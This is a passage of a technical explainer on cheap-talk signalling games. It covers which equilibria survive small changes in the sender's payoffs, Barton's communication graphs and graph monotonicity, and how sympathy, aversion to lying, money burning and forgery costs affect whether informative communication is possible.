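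The proof is easiest to follow when there are no ties like those above. If babbling can achieve the best payoff s, there is nothing to prove, because babbling is always robust. Otherwise, suppose the lower of the two peaks is on the left. Its top is a flat step at height s, where one action is best for the receiver over a range of beliefs that doesn't include the prior. Let the lower posterior be the end of this step farthest from the prior.

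To the right of the prior, the graph must cross height s, and the receiver is indifferent between two actions there. Take the crossing furthest to the right as the upper posterior and the far end of the left step as the lower one. The posteriors share no optimal action, because a shared action would have to be optimal both on the left step and at the prior, and no action is. If the lower posterior is a belief of 0, the receiver has one optimal action there and two at the upper posterior, which makes three. Otherwise the receiver has two optimal actions at each posterior, which makes four. The equilibrium is robust in either case. Steg and colleagues' own proof uses the graphical criterion and also covers games with ties.

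In the game with four actions, the left step at height 2 runs from 1/8 to 1/4. The robust equilibrium with payoff 2 uses the posterior 1/8, where the customer buys the returnable version for certain although he is equally happy with the other one. He has to be willing to switch between them to offset small changes in the sender's payoffs.

### Most of the upper range is only weakly stabilized

Barton analyses a game closely related to the one with four actions and finds only one informative equilibrium that a perturbation can strongly stabilize. The corresponding equilibrium in the four-action game has posteriors 0 and 3/4 and gives the sender a payoff of 1. Perturbations can weakly but not strongly stabilize the equilibria with posteriors 1/8 and 3/4 and payoffs strictly between 1 and 2. They cannot even weakly stabilize the equilibria with posteriors 1/4 and 3/4, because these require an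 exact ratio of commissions, as does the salesperson's equilibrium with payoff 1/2.

Barton explains the difference with a graph whose axes are the sender's payoffs in the two states. A transparent payoff is the same in both states, so it lies on the diagonal. In the game with four actions, the sender's possible payoffs from replies to message 1 run along the diagonal from 1 to 2, and those from replies to message 2 run from 0 to 3. The sender is indifferent between the messages in both states wherever these segments overlap. They overlap from 1 to 2, so there is a continuum of equilibria.

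The perturbation that selected the equilibrium with payoff 1.5 raises the payoff from product 2 by 0.01 and lowers the payoff from no sale by 0.01, both in state 2. The segment for message 2 now starts slightly below the diagonal and ends slightly above it, so it crosses the other segment only once. The lines are almost parallel, so a small shift in one of them moves the crossing a long way. If the loss from no sale is 0.015 instead of 0.01, the crossing moves to 1.8, and if it is 0.005, to 1. Dividing all these payoff changes by a thousand would not bring these crossings closer together, because the angle between the lines would shrink in the same proportion.

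More generally, let the sender gain αε from selling product 2 in state 2 and lose βε from no sale there, where α and β are positive. The crossing is at 3β/(α + β), so the outcome depends on the ratio of β to α, however small ε is:

| Loss β compared with gain α | Posteriors | Sender's payoff as ε goes to 0 | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less than half** | 0 and 3/4 | 1 | 3.67 |
| **Between half and twice** | 1/8 and 3/4 | 3β/(α + β), between 1 and 2 | 3.2 |
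| **More than twice** | 1/2 (no information) | 0 | 3 |

When the loss is less than half the gain, the ratio of loss to gain can change without affecting the limit. The customer has to make the sender indifferent only in state 1, and a small change in the sender's payoffs requires a similarly small change in the customer's mixture. When the loss is between half and twice the gain, every change in the ratio selects a different equilibrium.

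The sender's best payoff, 2, is at the edge of this middle range. Equilibria with payoffs close to 2 exist for an open set of directions in which the loss is slightly less than twice the gain, which is enough for robustness. If the loss is slightly more than twice the gain, the customer buys nothing. No O-stable equilibrium gives the sender 2, because every equilibrium with that payoff has two uncertain posteriors and so requires her to be indifferent in both states. The main theorem therefore does not extend to O-stability. According to the 2023 draft, the theorem makes sender-optimal equilibria more plausible empirically, but in this game that argument is weak unless one has a reason to expect a particular ratio of loss to gain. The O-stable equilibrium gives the sender half her best payoff and is better for the customer.

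### The limit of two states

Steg and colleagues studied several games with three states and found none where the sender's best payoff isn't robust, but they have not proved that it always is. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line, so there are no outermost points to the left and right of the prior and no obvious candidate for a robust equilibrium. Many more equilibria can also lead to the same outcome, and filling in valleys no longer gives the sender's best payoff, even if we ignore robustness.

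The graphical criterion first appeared in the 2024 version of the paper. Steg and colleagues issued another version as a Bielefeld University working paper in August 2025, which has the same abstract and still limits the result to two states. Barton notes that O-stability is easier to analyse with more than two states.

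## Which equilibria pass with more than two states?

The counting rule and the graphical criterion both treat a belief as a point on a line, which works only with two states. For games with more states, Barton ignores the exact beliefs and looks only at which messages the sender uses in which states. This is enough to determine whether an equilibrium is O-stable for some open set O of payoff changes, and to find the largest such set.

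### Communication graphs

Barton's communication graph has a node for every state and a node for every message. A line joins a state to a message if the sender ever sends that message in that state. Messages that lead to the same reply count as one, because merging them changes nothing in cheap talk.

In the salesperson's best equilibrium, she sends message 1 only in state 1 and message 2 in both states. The graph is a chain:

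message 1 – state 1 – message 2 – state 2

In her equilibrium with payoff 1/2, she sends both messages in both states, so the graph has four lines that form a closed loop.

More shapes are possible with a third product. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and product 1 suits the customer in state 1, product 2 in state 2 and product 3 in state 3. He gets 4 from a suitable product, 0 from an unsuitable one and 3 from buying nothing, so he buys a product only if his posterior on its state is at least 3/4. The salesperson gets 1, 2 or 3 from selling product 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if he buys nothing. Suppose he always buys product 1 after message 1, buys product 2 half the time after message 2, and buys product 3 a third of the time after message 3. Every message is then worth 1 to her, so she is willing to follow any of these strategies:

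| Graph | In state 1 she sends | In state 2 she sends | In state 3 she sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Connected, no cycle** | Each message a third of the time | Message 2 | Message 3 |
| **Split, no cycle** | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 2 |
| **Connected, with a cycle** | Message 1 (3/4) or 2 (1/4) | Message 2 (3/4) or 3 (1/4) | Message 3 (3/4) or 1 (1/4) |
| **Split, with a cycle** | Message 1 | Message 2 (3/4) or 3 (1/4) | Message 3 (3/4) or 2 (1/4) |

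A graph is connected if its lines lead from any node to any other. It has a cycle if some path returns to its starting point without using a line twice. A connected graph without cycles is a tree. If the graph splits into separate pieces, the receiver always learns which piece the state belongs to. In the last row, for example, the customer always learns whether the state is 1.

Three of these strategies are equilibria, because the customer's posterior on the matching state is exactly 3/4 after messages 2 and 3 and at least 3/4 after message 1. The exception is the strategy with the split graph without a cycle, where message 2 leaves states 2 and 3 equally likely, so the customer would buy nothing. It would be an equilibrium only if state 2 were exactly three times as likely as state 3.

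### Why equilibria without cycles are trees

That exception illustrates a general result. For generic receiver payoffs, Barton proves that every equilibrium without cycles has a connected graph, so the graph is a tree. In each such equilibrium, exactly one message leads to a pure action, and every other message leads to a mixture of exactly two actions. If we count equilibria that give the receiver the same information as a single equilibrium, there are only finitely many of them, and no two share a graph. Under mild conditions, the same holds for any given receiver payoffs if the prior is generic.

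Barton's 2024 draft explains the result by counting. A tree with n states and k messages has n + k − 1 lines. The sender's probabilities in each state must add up to one, leaving her k − 1 to choose freely. A message that leads to a mixture of two actions uses up one of these, because its posterior must make the receiver exactly indifferent. A mixture of three actions would use up two. So at most k − 1 messages can lead to mixtures, and at least one must lead to a pure action. No more than one can, because the sender is never indifferent between two different pure actions. The other k − 1 messages therefore have one free probability each, enough for a mixture of two actions but not three.

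If the graph splits into two trees, it has one fewer line, and each tree needs its own message with a pure reply. The sender would then have to be indifferent between two pure actions, which the assumption rules out.

The conditions on the posteriors also determine the sender's probabilities, which one can find by starting at the end of the tree farthest from the pure reply. Take this chain for the game with three products:

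message 1 – state 1 – message 2 – state 2 – message 3 – state 3

In state 3 she always sends message 3. To bring the posterior after message 3 down to 3/4, she must also send it with probability 1/3 in state 2. She sends message 2 with the remaining probability of 2/3 in state 2, so she must also send message 2 with probability 2/9 in state 1. The rest of the time in state 1 she sends message 1, and the customer, now certain of the state, buys product 1.

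Only three trees in this game allow any sales. Messages 2 and 3 must each have one extra line, to a state whose product they don't recommend, because otherwise the customer would be certain of the state and would not mix. Each message has two possible extra lines, so there are four graphs. The three trees are the chain above, the same chain with products 2 and 3 swapped, and the star in the table's first row, where state 1 is joined to every message. The fourth graph is the split graph, which has a cycle and so is not a tree.

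### Adding up indifferences along a path

Now let the sender's payoffs change from u to u + εv, and write v(m, t) for the change, per unit of ε, in her payoff from the receiver's reply to message m in state t. The receiver can compensate by adjusting his mixture after m a little. To first order, this adds some amount w(m) to her payoff from m. The amount is the same in every state, because her original payoffs don't depend on the state. If every message was originally worth s to her, message m is now worth approximately

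s + εv(m, t) + w(m)

in state t.

Suppose the graph contains the path t₁ – m₁ – t₂ – m₂ – t₃ – m₃. In state t₂ the sender uses both m₁ and m₂, and in state t₃ she uses both m₂ and m₃, so she must be indifferent in both states:

w(m₂) − w(m₁) = ε[v(m₁, t₂) − v(m₂, t₂)]

w(m₃) − w(m₂) = ε[v(m₂, t₃) − v(m₃, t₃)].

Adding the two equations gives w(m₃) − w(m₁), the compensation that the receiver must build into m₃ relative to m₁. In state t₁ the sender uses m₁, and this compensation must not tempt her to use m₃ instead. That requires

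v(m₁, t₁) − v(m₃, t₁) > [v(m₁, t₂) − v(m₂, t₂)] + [v(m₂, t₃) − v(m₃, t₃)].

The inequality is strict because it must still hold when the direction v shifts slightly. We can also move everything to the left:

[v(m₁, t₁) − v(m₃, t₁)] + [v(m₂, t₂) − v(m₁, t₂)] + [v(m₃, t₃) − v(m₂, t₃)] > 0.

Each bracket compares the message after a state with the message before it, where m₃ counts as the message before t₁. A path has one bracket for each of its states. Barton calls a direction v graph-monotone if the inequality holds for every path with at least two states that runs from a state to a message. In a tree, only one path leads from a state to a given message, so there is one inequality for each pair of a state and a message that the sender doesn't use in that state.

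### The salesperson's single inequality

In the salesperson's best equilibrium, the only line missing from the graph is the one between state 2 and message 1. The path between them is state 2 – message 2 – state 1 – message 1, and it gives the inequality

v(message 2, state 2) − v(message 1, state 2) > v(message 2, state 1) − v(message 1, state 1).

Message 2 gives her an even chance of selling product 2 or nothing, while message 1 guarantees a sale of product 1. The perturbation must therefore make her prefer the gamble to the sure sale more strongly in state 2 than in state 1. This agrees with the earlier finding that the equilibrium survives if product 1 is worth a larger fraction of product 2's value in state 1 than in state 2.

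Reversing a direction reverses the inequality, so half of all directions satisfy it.

As a check, let v be the customer's own payoffs. In state 2 he gets 3.5 on average from the gamble and 0 from product 1, a difference of 3.5. In state 1 he gets 1.5 from the gamble and 4 from product 1, a difference of −2.5. Since 3.5 is greater than −2.5, the equilibrium survives. Subtracting his payoffs instead of adding them reverses both signs, and −3.5 is not greater than 2.5, so slight ill will destroys the equilibrium.

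### Why no direction can preserve a cycle

The salesperson's equilibrium with payoff 1/2 has the same path from state 2 to message 1, so it requires the same inequality. But she also sends message 1 in state 2 and message 2 in state 1, which adds the path state 2 – message 1 – state 1 – message 2 to the graph. That path requires the opposite inequality, and no direction satisfies both.

The same thing happens with every cycle. Reversing the cycle swaps the messages before and after each state, so every bracket changes sign. The sum would have to be positive in both directions, which is impossible.

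A graph-monotone direction always exists for graphs without cycles. Lowering v(m, t) enough whenever the sender doesn't use message m in state t produces one, because each such term appears in only one inequality and can be lowered to satisfy it without affecting the others. This construction changes payoffs separately for each message. According to Barton's 2024 draft, finding a suitable direction can be more complicated if only the payoffs from actions can change, because several of the receiver's mixtures may use the same few actions.

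Ruling out cycles can exclude the equilibrium that is best for the customer. With three products, the split equilibrium, whose graph has a cycle, gives him an average payoff of 3.33, compared with 3.26 from either chain and 3.11 from the star. The salesperson gets 1 in all of them. But in the split equilibrium she must be indifferent between messages 2 and 3 in both state 2 and state 3, which is possible only if the ratio of the commissions on products 2 and 3 is exactly the same in both states.

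### The theorem

Barton proves that, for generic receiver payoffs, an equilibrium in which no two messages lead to the same pure action is O-stable exactly when every direction in O is graph-monotone. The graph-monotone directions are therefore the largest set O for which the equilibrium is O-stable. An equilibrium is O-stable for some O if and only if its graph has no cycle.

To see why graph monotonicity is necessary, suppose O contains a direction that is not graph-monotone. Because O is open, it also contains a direction for which the sum of brackets along some path is strictly negative. If there were equilibria close to the original one, then in each state on the path the sender would like the message after that state at least as much as the message before it. When we add these comparisons, the original payoffs cancel because they don't depend on the state, leaving only the sum of brackets.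 That sum therefore cannot be negative, which contradicts our choice of direction.

To show that graph monotonicity is also sufficient, Barton keeps the sender's strategy fixed and adjusts only the receiver's mixtures. The adjustment starts at the message with the pure reply, which stays fixed, and moves outward along the tree. In each state it reaches, the reply to one message is already set, and the receiver must make the other messages the sender uses there equally attractive to her. Each of these messages leads to a mixture of two actions, one worth more to the sender than her equilibrium payoff and one worth less, so by the intermediate value theorem a small shift in the mixture is enough. The posteriors don't change, so the receiver is still willing to mix. Graph monotonicity then ensures that the sender doesn't gain by sending a message she doesn't use in her state.

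With three products, which trees survive depends on the direction of the payoff change. Suppose the salesperson gets a bonus of ε = 0.1 for selling the product that suits the customer. In the star she must be indifferent among all three messages in state 1, where product 1 is now worth 1.1 to her. The customer therefore buys product 2 with probability 0.55 after message 2 and product 3 with probability 0.367 after message 3. Message 2 is then worth 2.1 × 0.55 = 1.155 to her in state 2, and message 3 is worth about 1.137 in state 3. In both states the other messages are worth at most 1.1, so the star survives.

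The chain that ends in state 3 does not survive. It also requires a probability of 0.55 after message 2, which makes message 2 worth 1.155 in state 2. She must be indifferent between messages 2 and 3 in that state, so message 3 is also worth 1.155 there. But selling product 3 pays her the same in states 1 and 2, so message 3 is worth 1.155 in state 1 too, which is more than the 1.1 she gets from the messages she sends there in equilibrium. The other chain fails for the same reason. A bonus for suitable products thus selects the tree that is worst for the customer. If the perturbation instead raises the value of the higher-commission products by more in higher-numbered states, the chain can survive while the star does not.

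### Private disturbances

Graph monotonicity is also the right condition when only the sender knows the exact perturbation, because O-stability and Harsanyi O-stability coincide for these equilibria.

The proof needs a different way to choose the receiver's mixtures, because he can no longer make every type of sender indifferent and must instead make the right fraction of types prefer each message. In the star, each of the three messages must be the favorite of a third of the types in state 1, and the receiver can adjust only his replies to messages 2 and 3.

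With two messages, the intermediate value theorem is again enough. As the reply to one message improves, the fraction of types who choose that message rises from none to all, so it passes through the required value. With three or more messages, improving one reply also draws types away from the other messages, so the receiver must choose all the mixtures together. Barton does this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set of points to each point. The argument requires that the mixture after each message can vary from one that would lead no type to choose the message to one that would lead every type to choose it. When ε is small, the types differ so little that a narrow range of mixtures is enough.

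### The parallel with transfers

The amounts w(m) work like payments attached to messages. A similar problem arises in mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules for people with private information. A designer wants each type of person to choose a particular allocation and can attach a payment to each allocation, but the payment cannot depend on the person's type. Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that suitable payments exist exactly when the plan is cyclically monotone. This means that if any group of types passed their allocations round in a circle, the total value they place on them would not rise.

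| Mechanism design | Cheap talk |
|---|---|
| Type | State |
| Allocation | Message and the reply to it |
| Value of an allocation to a type | v(m, t) |
| Payment | Adjustment w(m) in the receiver's reply |

Cyclic monotonicity applies to any sequence of types, while graph monotonicity applies only to states and messages that lie along a path in the graph. Barton shows that the strict version of cyclic monotonicity is equivalent to graph monotonicity when the graph is a tree. They are also equivalent when the graph contains a cycle, because then no direction satisfies either condition. They differ when the graph is disconnected and has no cycles, but equilibria with such graphs do not occur for generic receiver payoffs.

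In the game with three products, there are six ways to pair the three messages one-to-one with the three states. The inequalities imply that one of the three trees survives exactly when pairing each message with its own state gives a higher total v than any of the other five pairings. No direction preserves more than one tree, apart from ties. If the payoff changes in the three states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each pairing is equally likely to have the highest total, so the chance that any tree survives is one in six. The same argument gives one in two for the two-state salesperson.

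### Limits of the result

The theorem requires finitely many states. Suppose instead that the state is a single number and the sender switches from one message to another at a threshold. She is indifferent only at the threshold, so the graph resembles a tree, and Barton expects that finite games can approximate such equilibria. If the state has two dimensions, as in the news network example, the border between two messages is a line. Any two states on it that are joined to both messages form a cycle with those messages. Barton does not know whether the method extends to these games.

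In cheap talk, assuming that no two messages lead to the same pure action loses no generality, because such messages can be merged. The condition matters when the sender's payoff depends on the message itself, for example because she dislikes lying. Suppose two messages with the same pure reply belong to the same connected piece of the graph. If that reply is the receiver's only best reply to both messages, the equilibrium is not O-stable for any O. For instance, a sender who uses both messages in one state would need v to be exactly equal for the two, since the receiver cannot adjust either reply. If he has another best reply to one of the messages, he can mix in a little of it, which changes that message's value to the sender in one direction only. The equilibrium can then be O-stable, but the perturbation must satisfy a further inequality, which ensures that the adjustment needed is in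 that direction. If the messages belong to separate pieces, the equilibrium can be O-stable even though its graph is disconnected. This requires the receiver to have the same best action at two beliefs that have no possible state in common, and the perturbation must satisfy further inequalities that compare the pieces.

The theorem also covers only perturbations that shrink to zero. Barton's 2024 draft extends the analysis to larger ones, as long as the sender ranks the receiver's pure actions in the same order in every state. Any equilibrium of such a game gives the receiver the same information as some equilibrium of a game with transparent preferences and the same ranking. With two states, an equilibrium that survives a small change in some direction also survives larger changes in that direction until the ranking changes.

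With more states, graph monotonicity is not enough to guarantee this. The 2024 draft gives a stronger, sufficient condition that compares each state on a path with the next. Take any action *a* in the reply to the message between the two states, and any action *b* in the reply to the last message on the path. The sender's preference for *a* over *b* must be at least as strong in the earlier state as in the next. Graph monotonicity is weaker because it concerns whole mixtures and allows a surplus at one step to offset a shortfall at another.

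In the two-state salesperson example, suppose she gets a bonus b for selling the suitable product. The best equilibrium survives for any b below 1, with the customer buying product 2 with probability (1 + b)/2 after message 2. When b reaches 1, in state 1 she values selling product 1 as much as selling product 2. She then has no reason to misreport the state, so full disclosure, whose graph is split, becomes an equilibrium.

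## Which small motives in the sender keep communication possible?

A salesperson whose commission doesn't depend on the facts may still care a little about the customer, dislike lying, or worry that someone will spot a forged document. Each motive changes her payoffs in some direction, and it protects an equilibrium if that direction is graph-monotone, so that it doesn't tempt her to send a message in a state where she never sends it in equilibrium. With two states, caring about the customer and disliking lying both protect every equilibrium whose graph has no cycle. With three or more states, each of these two motives can fail to protect an equilibrium that the other protects.

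### Sympathy when the states have an order

Sympathy adds a small multiple of the receiver's payoff to the sender's. Barton proves that it protects an equilibrium if the states can be put in an order that fits both the receiver's payoffs and the sender's messages. The payoffs fit if they satisfy single crossing, which means that for any two actions, the receiver's gain from taking one instead of the other always rises or always falls as the state rises. The messages fit if each covers an interval of states, so that for any two messages, the states in which the sender sends one are no higher than the states in which the sender sends the other.

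Suppose the sender is indifferent between a low message and a higher one in some state. In any lower state the receiver gains more from the low message, so a sympathetic sender strictly prefers it there. Adding up these comparisons along a path gives graph monotonicity. The sympathy need not be tiny. Barton's 2024 draft shows that an equilibrium with the same information exists as long as sympathy leaves the sender's ranking of the receiver's actions unchanged.

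The investment broker, who earns a fee on every unit traded, shows what the interval condition does. Suppose the investor's ideal holding of an asset is 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely, and he now holds 1/2. If the fee is too small to influence him, he moves to his estimate of the ideal. Two of the equilibria for a broker without sympathy are these:

| Ideal holding is 0 | Ideal holding is 1/2 | Ideal holding is 1 | Size of the trade |
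|---|---|---|---|
| "Sell" | "Buy" or "sell", half each | "Buy" | 1/3 |
| "Sell" | "Buy" | "Buy" or "sell", half each | 1/6 |

In the first equilibrium, the messages cover intervals. A sympathetic broker is still indifferent when the ideal is 1/2, because both trades leave the investor equally far from it. At 0 and 1 she now strictly prefers to give the right advice. If she also has a slight private taste for purchases, she says "buy" a little more often at 1/2. This makes "buy" less informative, so the investor buys less in response, and the broker is indifferent again.

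The second equilibrium breaks down. When the ideal is 1, a sympathetic broker says "sell" only if it leads to a larger trade than "buy" does. But then she would also say "sell" when the ideal is 1/2, where the equilibrium requires her to say "buy".

Barton generalizes the example to receivers whose best reply moves one step at a time as their beliefs change, and to senders who gain most from extreme actions in either direction. In this setting, exactly one informative equilibrium survives with sympathy, the one the sender likes best.

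### Sympathy that ends communication

In Barton's insurance example, sympathy has the opposite effect. A salesperson knows what cover suits a customer. In state n, the customer's present minimal cover is enough. In state p, he faces a few specific risks, which a cheap partial policy covers. In state f, he faces risks that only an expensive full policy covers.

| Action | Customer's payoff in state n | In state p | In state f | Salesperson's payoff |
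|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy nothing** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Partial policy** | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| **Full policy** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Let the three states have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Without advice the customer buys nothing. If the salesperson's preferences are transparent, she can do better with an equilibrium that has this graph:

state p – "partial" – state n – "full" – state f

The sender always says "full" in state f and says it a fifth of the time in state n. After hearing "full", the customer assigns probability 5/6 to f, which leaves him indifferent between the full policy and nothing, and he buys the policy with probability 3/4. After "partial", he always buys the partial policy. Either message gives the sender an expected payoff of 3, and the customer's average payoff rises from 5 to 5.32.

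Graph monotonicity fails on the path from state p through "partial" and state n to "full". On this path, it requires the salesperson to prefer "partial" to "full" more strongly in state p than in state n. But the customer gains 7 − 5.75 = 1.25 from "partial" instead of "full" in state p, and 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 in state n, where the full policy is worth nothing to him. A sympathetic salesperson is therefore more reluctant to say "full" in state n than in state p, although the equilibrium requires her to say it in state n.

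Suppose the sender's payoff includes a tenth of the customer's. In state n, saying "partial" is then worth 3.3 to her, and saying "full" is worth the same only if the customer responds to it by buying the full policy with probability 0.8. With that probability, "full" is worth 3.78 to her in state p, and "partial" only 3.7. She would therefore say "full" in state p too, and the customer would no longer have a reason to buy a partial policy after hearing "partial".

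Other ways of pooling the states don't help. If the seller ever says "full" in state n, the same comparison makes her say it every time in state p. If she never says it in state n, "full" comes only from states p and f, where the customer prefers the full policy to nothing, so "full" is worth more than 3, the most that "partial" can be worth. Barton concludes that sympathy protects no informative equilibrium of this game, whatever the prior. The seller sells nothing, so her sympathy leaves both her and the customer worse off.

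An investor who becomes more optimistic passes through every intermediate holding, but a customer who is sure that he isn't in state p goes straight from no purchase to the full policy as f becomes more likely, because the partial policy is useless in both n and f. "Full" therefore has to pool n with f and leave out p, which lies between them in any natural order of need.

The usual rule of thumb, that closer interests make for better communication, is thus unreliable here. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, find the same thing in cheap talk more broadly. With two actions, the alignment of preferences determines whether an informative equilibrium exists. With more actions it generally doesn't, and one may exist even when the preferences are perfectly misaligned. In Barton's game, a different leaning in the salesperson could protect the equilibrium,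 enough added sympathy would overturn it, and some added ill will would restore it. (Ill will ends communication when it is her only departure from transparent preferences.)

### Burning money

The sympathetic salesperson can recover most of her income if she is able to destroy money in public, for example on a lavish advertising campaign. Suppose she burns 1.3 whenever she says "full", and the customer then buys the full policy for certain. If she says "partial" she burns nothing, and he buys the partial policy with probability 0.9. Both messages are worth 2.7 to her. This permits a different graph:

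state n – "partial" – state p – "full" – state f

She always says "partial" in state n and says it three quarters of the time in state p. The two states are then equally likely after "partial", so the customer is indifferent between buying the partial policy and buying nothing. After "full", he knows the state is p or f, and the full policy is best for him given their probabilities.

The salesperson now has to be indifferent in state p, and sympathy gives her the right incentives in the other states. The customer's gain from "partial" instead of "full" is 0.8 in state p, 3.2 in state n and −2.8 in state f. A sympathetic salesperson who is indifferent in state p therefore strictly prefers "partial" in state n and "full" in state f.

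She must burn more than 1, the difference between the two commissions, so that the customer has to mix after "partial". If she can burn money in small steps, her payoff comes close to 3. Leaving out her small share in the customer's welfare, the payoffs are:

| Salesperson | Her payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent preferences, cheap talk | 3 | 5.32 |
| Slight sympathy, cheap talk | 0 | 5 |
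| Slight sympathy, burning money | Just under 3 | 5.4 |

The remedy works only if state p is at least as likely as state n, because otherwise p has too little probability to pool with n. Barton finds that when n is more likely, the informative equilibria do not survive sympathy, even with burning.

A sender with transparent preferences gains nothing from burning money. Suppose she ends up with a payoff of s after burning the amount each message requires. The receiver's replies must be worth at least s to her before the burning, so the same split of the prior guarantees her at least s after every message. By Lipnowski and Ravid's theorem, she could then get s from cheap talk alone. Burning money helps the sender in the insurance game only because sympathy has ruled out the graph that cheap talk needs.

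### A dislike of lying

Suppose each message is a claim about the state, and lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff, by the same amount for every lie she could tell in a given state. Informative equilibria need some lying, because the sender has to make her tempting messages less informative. The penalty for lying must therefore deter the lies that the equilibrium doesn't need but leave her willing to tell the others. Barton shows that this works for only two shapes of communication graph, assuming generic receiver payoffs and no two messages with the same pure reply.

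In one type of equilibrium, the sender sometimes truthfully discloses one state, and she can send one common message in every state. Only the common message is ever false. The best equilibrium of the original salesperson game is of this type, since message 2 is the only one she ever sends in the wrong state.

In the other shape, the sender lies in only one state, where she may use every message. In each of the other states she tells the truth, and no two of those states share a message. An example is the star in the three-product game, in which she uses every message in state 1.

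Longer chains fail. Take the chain from the three-product game:

"state 1" – state 1 – "state 2" – state 2 – "state 3" – state 3

In state 2 she must be willing to lie and say "state 3" rather than tell the truth. The customer must therefore make "state 3" more rewarding than "state 2" by just enough to offset her distaste for lying. In state 1 both claims are lies and equally distasteful, so she would choose the more rewarding one, "state 3", which the equilibrium doesn't allow. Giving the messages different meanings doesn't help, because some path in the chain always has this problem.

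A dislike of lying preserves the cheap-talk equilibrium of the insurance game, although sympathy destroys it. The salesperson lies only in state n, where she dislikes saying "partial" and "full" equally. In states p and f, her dislike of lying favours the truth, which she already tells.

Burning money can also help a sender who dislikes lying. Barton's 2024 draft describes such a sender, a broker who advises on a portfolio of several assets and earns by the volume of trade. Suppose she either discloses one particular state, which leads to a trade of 0.6, or sends a vague message covering the rest, which leads to 0.4. In cheap talk she can't equalize the two while disclosing only that state, because she can blur only the vague message, by sometimes sending it in the disclosed state, and that makes it worth even less. If she burns a little over 0.2 each time she discloses, the messages balance.

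### Costs that depend on how far the lie goes

Barton's theorem doesn't cover games like the news network's, where the state is a point in a square. Diehl and Kuzmics (2014) add lying costs to that kind of game in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*. In their first model, a message names a point in the square, and the cost of lying is proportional to the distance between that point and the true state.

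Some equilibria disappear when lying has a cost. Suppose all points of the unit square are equally likely and the sender wants the receiver's estimates of the two coordinates to have a high sum. She can draw a circle centred on the diagonal from (1,0) to (0,1), away from the midpoint, and report whether the state lies inside it. By symmetry, either report leads the receiver to estimate a point on that diagonal, where the coordinates sum to 1, so she is willing to report truthfully. Once lying has a cost, she is indifferent between the two reports only in states that are equally far from the two points she could name. Those states form a straight line, so the border between the reports can't be a circle.

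The equilibria that Chakraborty and Harbaugh constructed, in which a straight line divides the square, all survive. The sender only has to use two points that mirror each other across the line as her messages. The equilibrium message is then the smaller lie on either side, so she strictly prefers it everywhere except on the line itself. If private differences in her payoffs are small compared with the cost of lying, they move the border only slightly, so these equilibria also survive the uncertainty that destroyed them before.

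In Diehl and Kuzmics's second model, words have no fixed meaning and the sender minds only how far the receiver's estimate ends up from the truth. This is close to sympathy, since the receiver also wants his estimate to be accurate. She is indifferent only in states equally far from the two estimates, so the border has to be perpendicular to the line that joins them. That line must in turn run along one of her indifference lines, because the two estimates have to be almost equally good for her. Her payoffs therefore fix the angle of the border, and the prior determines whether a border at that angle produces suitable estimates:

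| Sender's payoff from estimates a₁ and a₂ | Prior | Straight-line equilibria that survive |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ + a₂ | Uniform on the unit square | All |
| 2a₁ + a₂ | Uniform on the unit square | Two |
| a₁ | Coordinates between −1 and 1, negatively correlated | None |

In the middle case the border must have a slope of 1/2, and only the two lines of that slope through a corner of the square give an equilibrium. One runs from (0, 1/2) to (1, 1) and produces the estimates (1/3, 5/6) and (5/9, 7/18), each worth 3/2 to the sender. In the last case she cares only about the first coordinate, so the border must be horizontal and her messages must be about the second. Learning that the second coordinate is high lowers the receiver's estimate of the first, so the sender would always deny it, and no informative equilibrium remains.

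The two models therefore differ on whether a conscience helps, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the truth. Barton's 2024 draft cites a 2008 experiment by Vanberg, in which a preference for keeping one's word explained behaviour better than guilt about misleading someone. That supports attaching costs to the words themselves, though keeping one's word is not quite the same as reporting a fact.

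### Evidence that is slightly hard to forge

Barton's last motive is to avoid forging evidence. The sender presents pieces of evidence, each of which rules out one state. She can forge any piece, but forging lowers her payoff slightly more than presenting a genuine one, perhaps because a check occasionally exposes the forgery. With this motive, every equilibrium whose graph has no cycle survives small changes in payoffs.

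The proof has the sender present, with each message, evidence against every state in which she never uses that message. All the evidence she shows in equilibrium is then genuine, and she would have to forge evidence to send a message she never uses in her state. Along a path in the graph, the costs of genuine evidence cancel, leaving only the extra cost of the one forgery, which is positive. So the direction is graph-monotone.

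In the three-product chain that a dislike of lying could not protect, the sender would show evidence against state 3 with message 2, and evidence against state 1 with message 3. In state 1 she can then send message 2 honestly but would have to forge the evidence for message 3. A uniform dislike of lying did not distinguish between these two messages. A vague claim can be true in every state that shares a message, unlike a claim about the exact state.

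Without cycles, different messages give the receiver different evidence. If two messages were both sent in the same two states, the four lines linking those states to those messages would form a cycle. If both were sent only in the same single state, the receiver would reply to them in the same way, so merging them would change nothing.

Slight forgery costs protect every such equilibrium, so they don't help an analyst choose among them. In the three-product game, the star and both chains survive, each with its own set of documents.

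### What an analyst must know about the speaker

When a speaker's pay doesn't depend on the facts, her small remaining motives determine whether she can inform anyone, so an analyst has to know how those motives vary with the facts. Suppose the insurance salesperson adds a tenth of the customer's payoff to her own and also dislikes lying. In state p, sympathy makes "full" worth 0.08 more to her than "partial", so the equilibrium survives only if lying lowers her payoff by at least 0.08. Two analysts who agree that she is kind and honest could still disagree about whether to expect that equilibrium.

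Whether communication survives also depends on how much the sender's private tastes vary. Suppose she has no sympathy for the customer, a lie costs her 0.1, and her value for selling a partial policy is equally likely to be anywhere within r of 3, with only she knowing the exact figure. The customer can keep a fifth of her types saying "full" in state n by making that message worth 3 − 0.6r. In state f, the type who most likes selling partial policies gets 3 + r − 0.1 from lying, so she tells the truth only if r is at most 0.0625. If r is larger, some types lie in state f as well, and the original pattern of messages breaks down even though every type dislikes lying.

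## What changes if the uncertainty is about information or about the receiver?

So far, players have been uncertain only about each other's tastes. Any payoff may differ slightly from the one in the original game, and these differences are independent across players. Players can also be unsure what the others know, and this uncertainty can eliminate equilibria that survive any small change in tastes.

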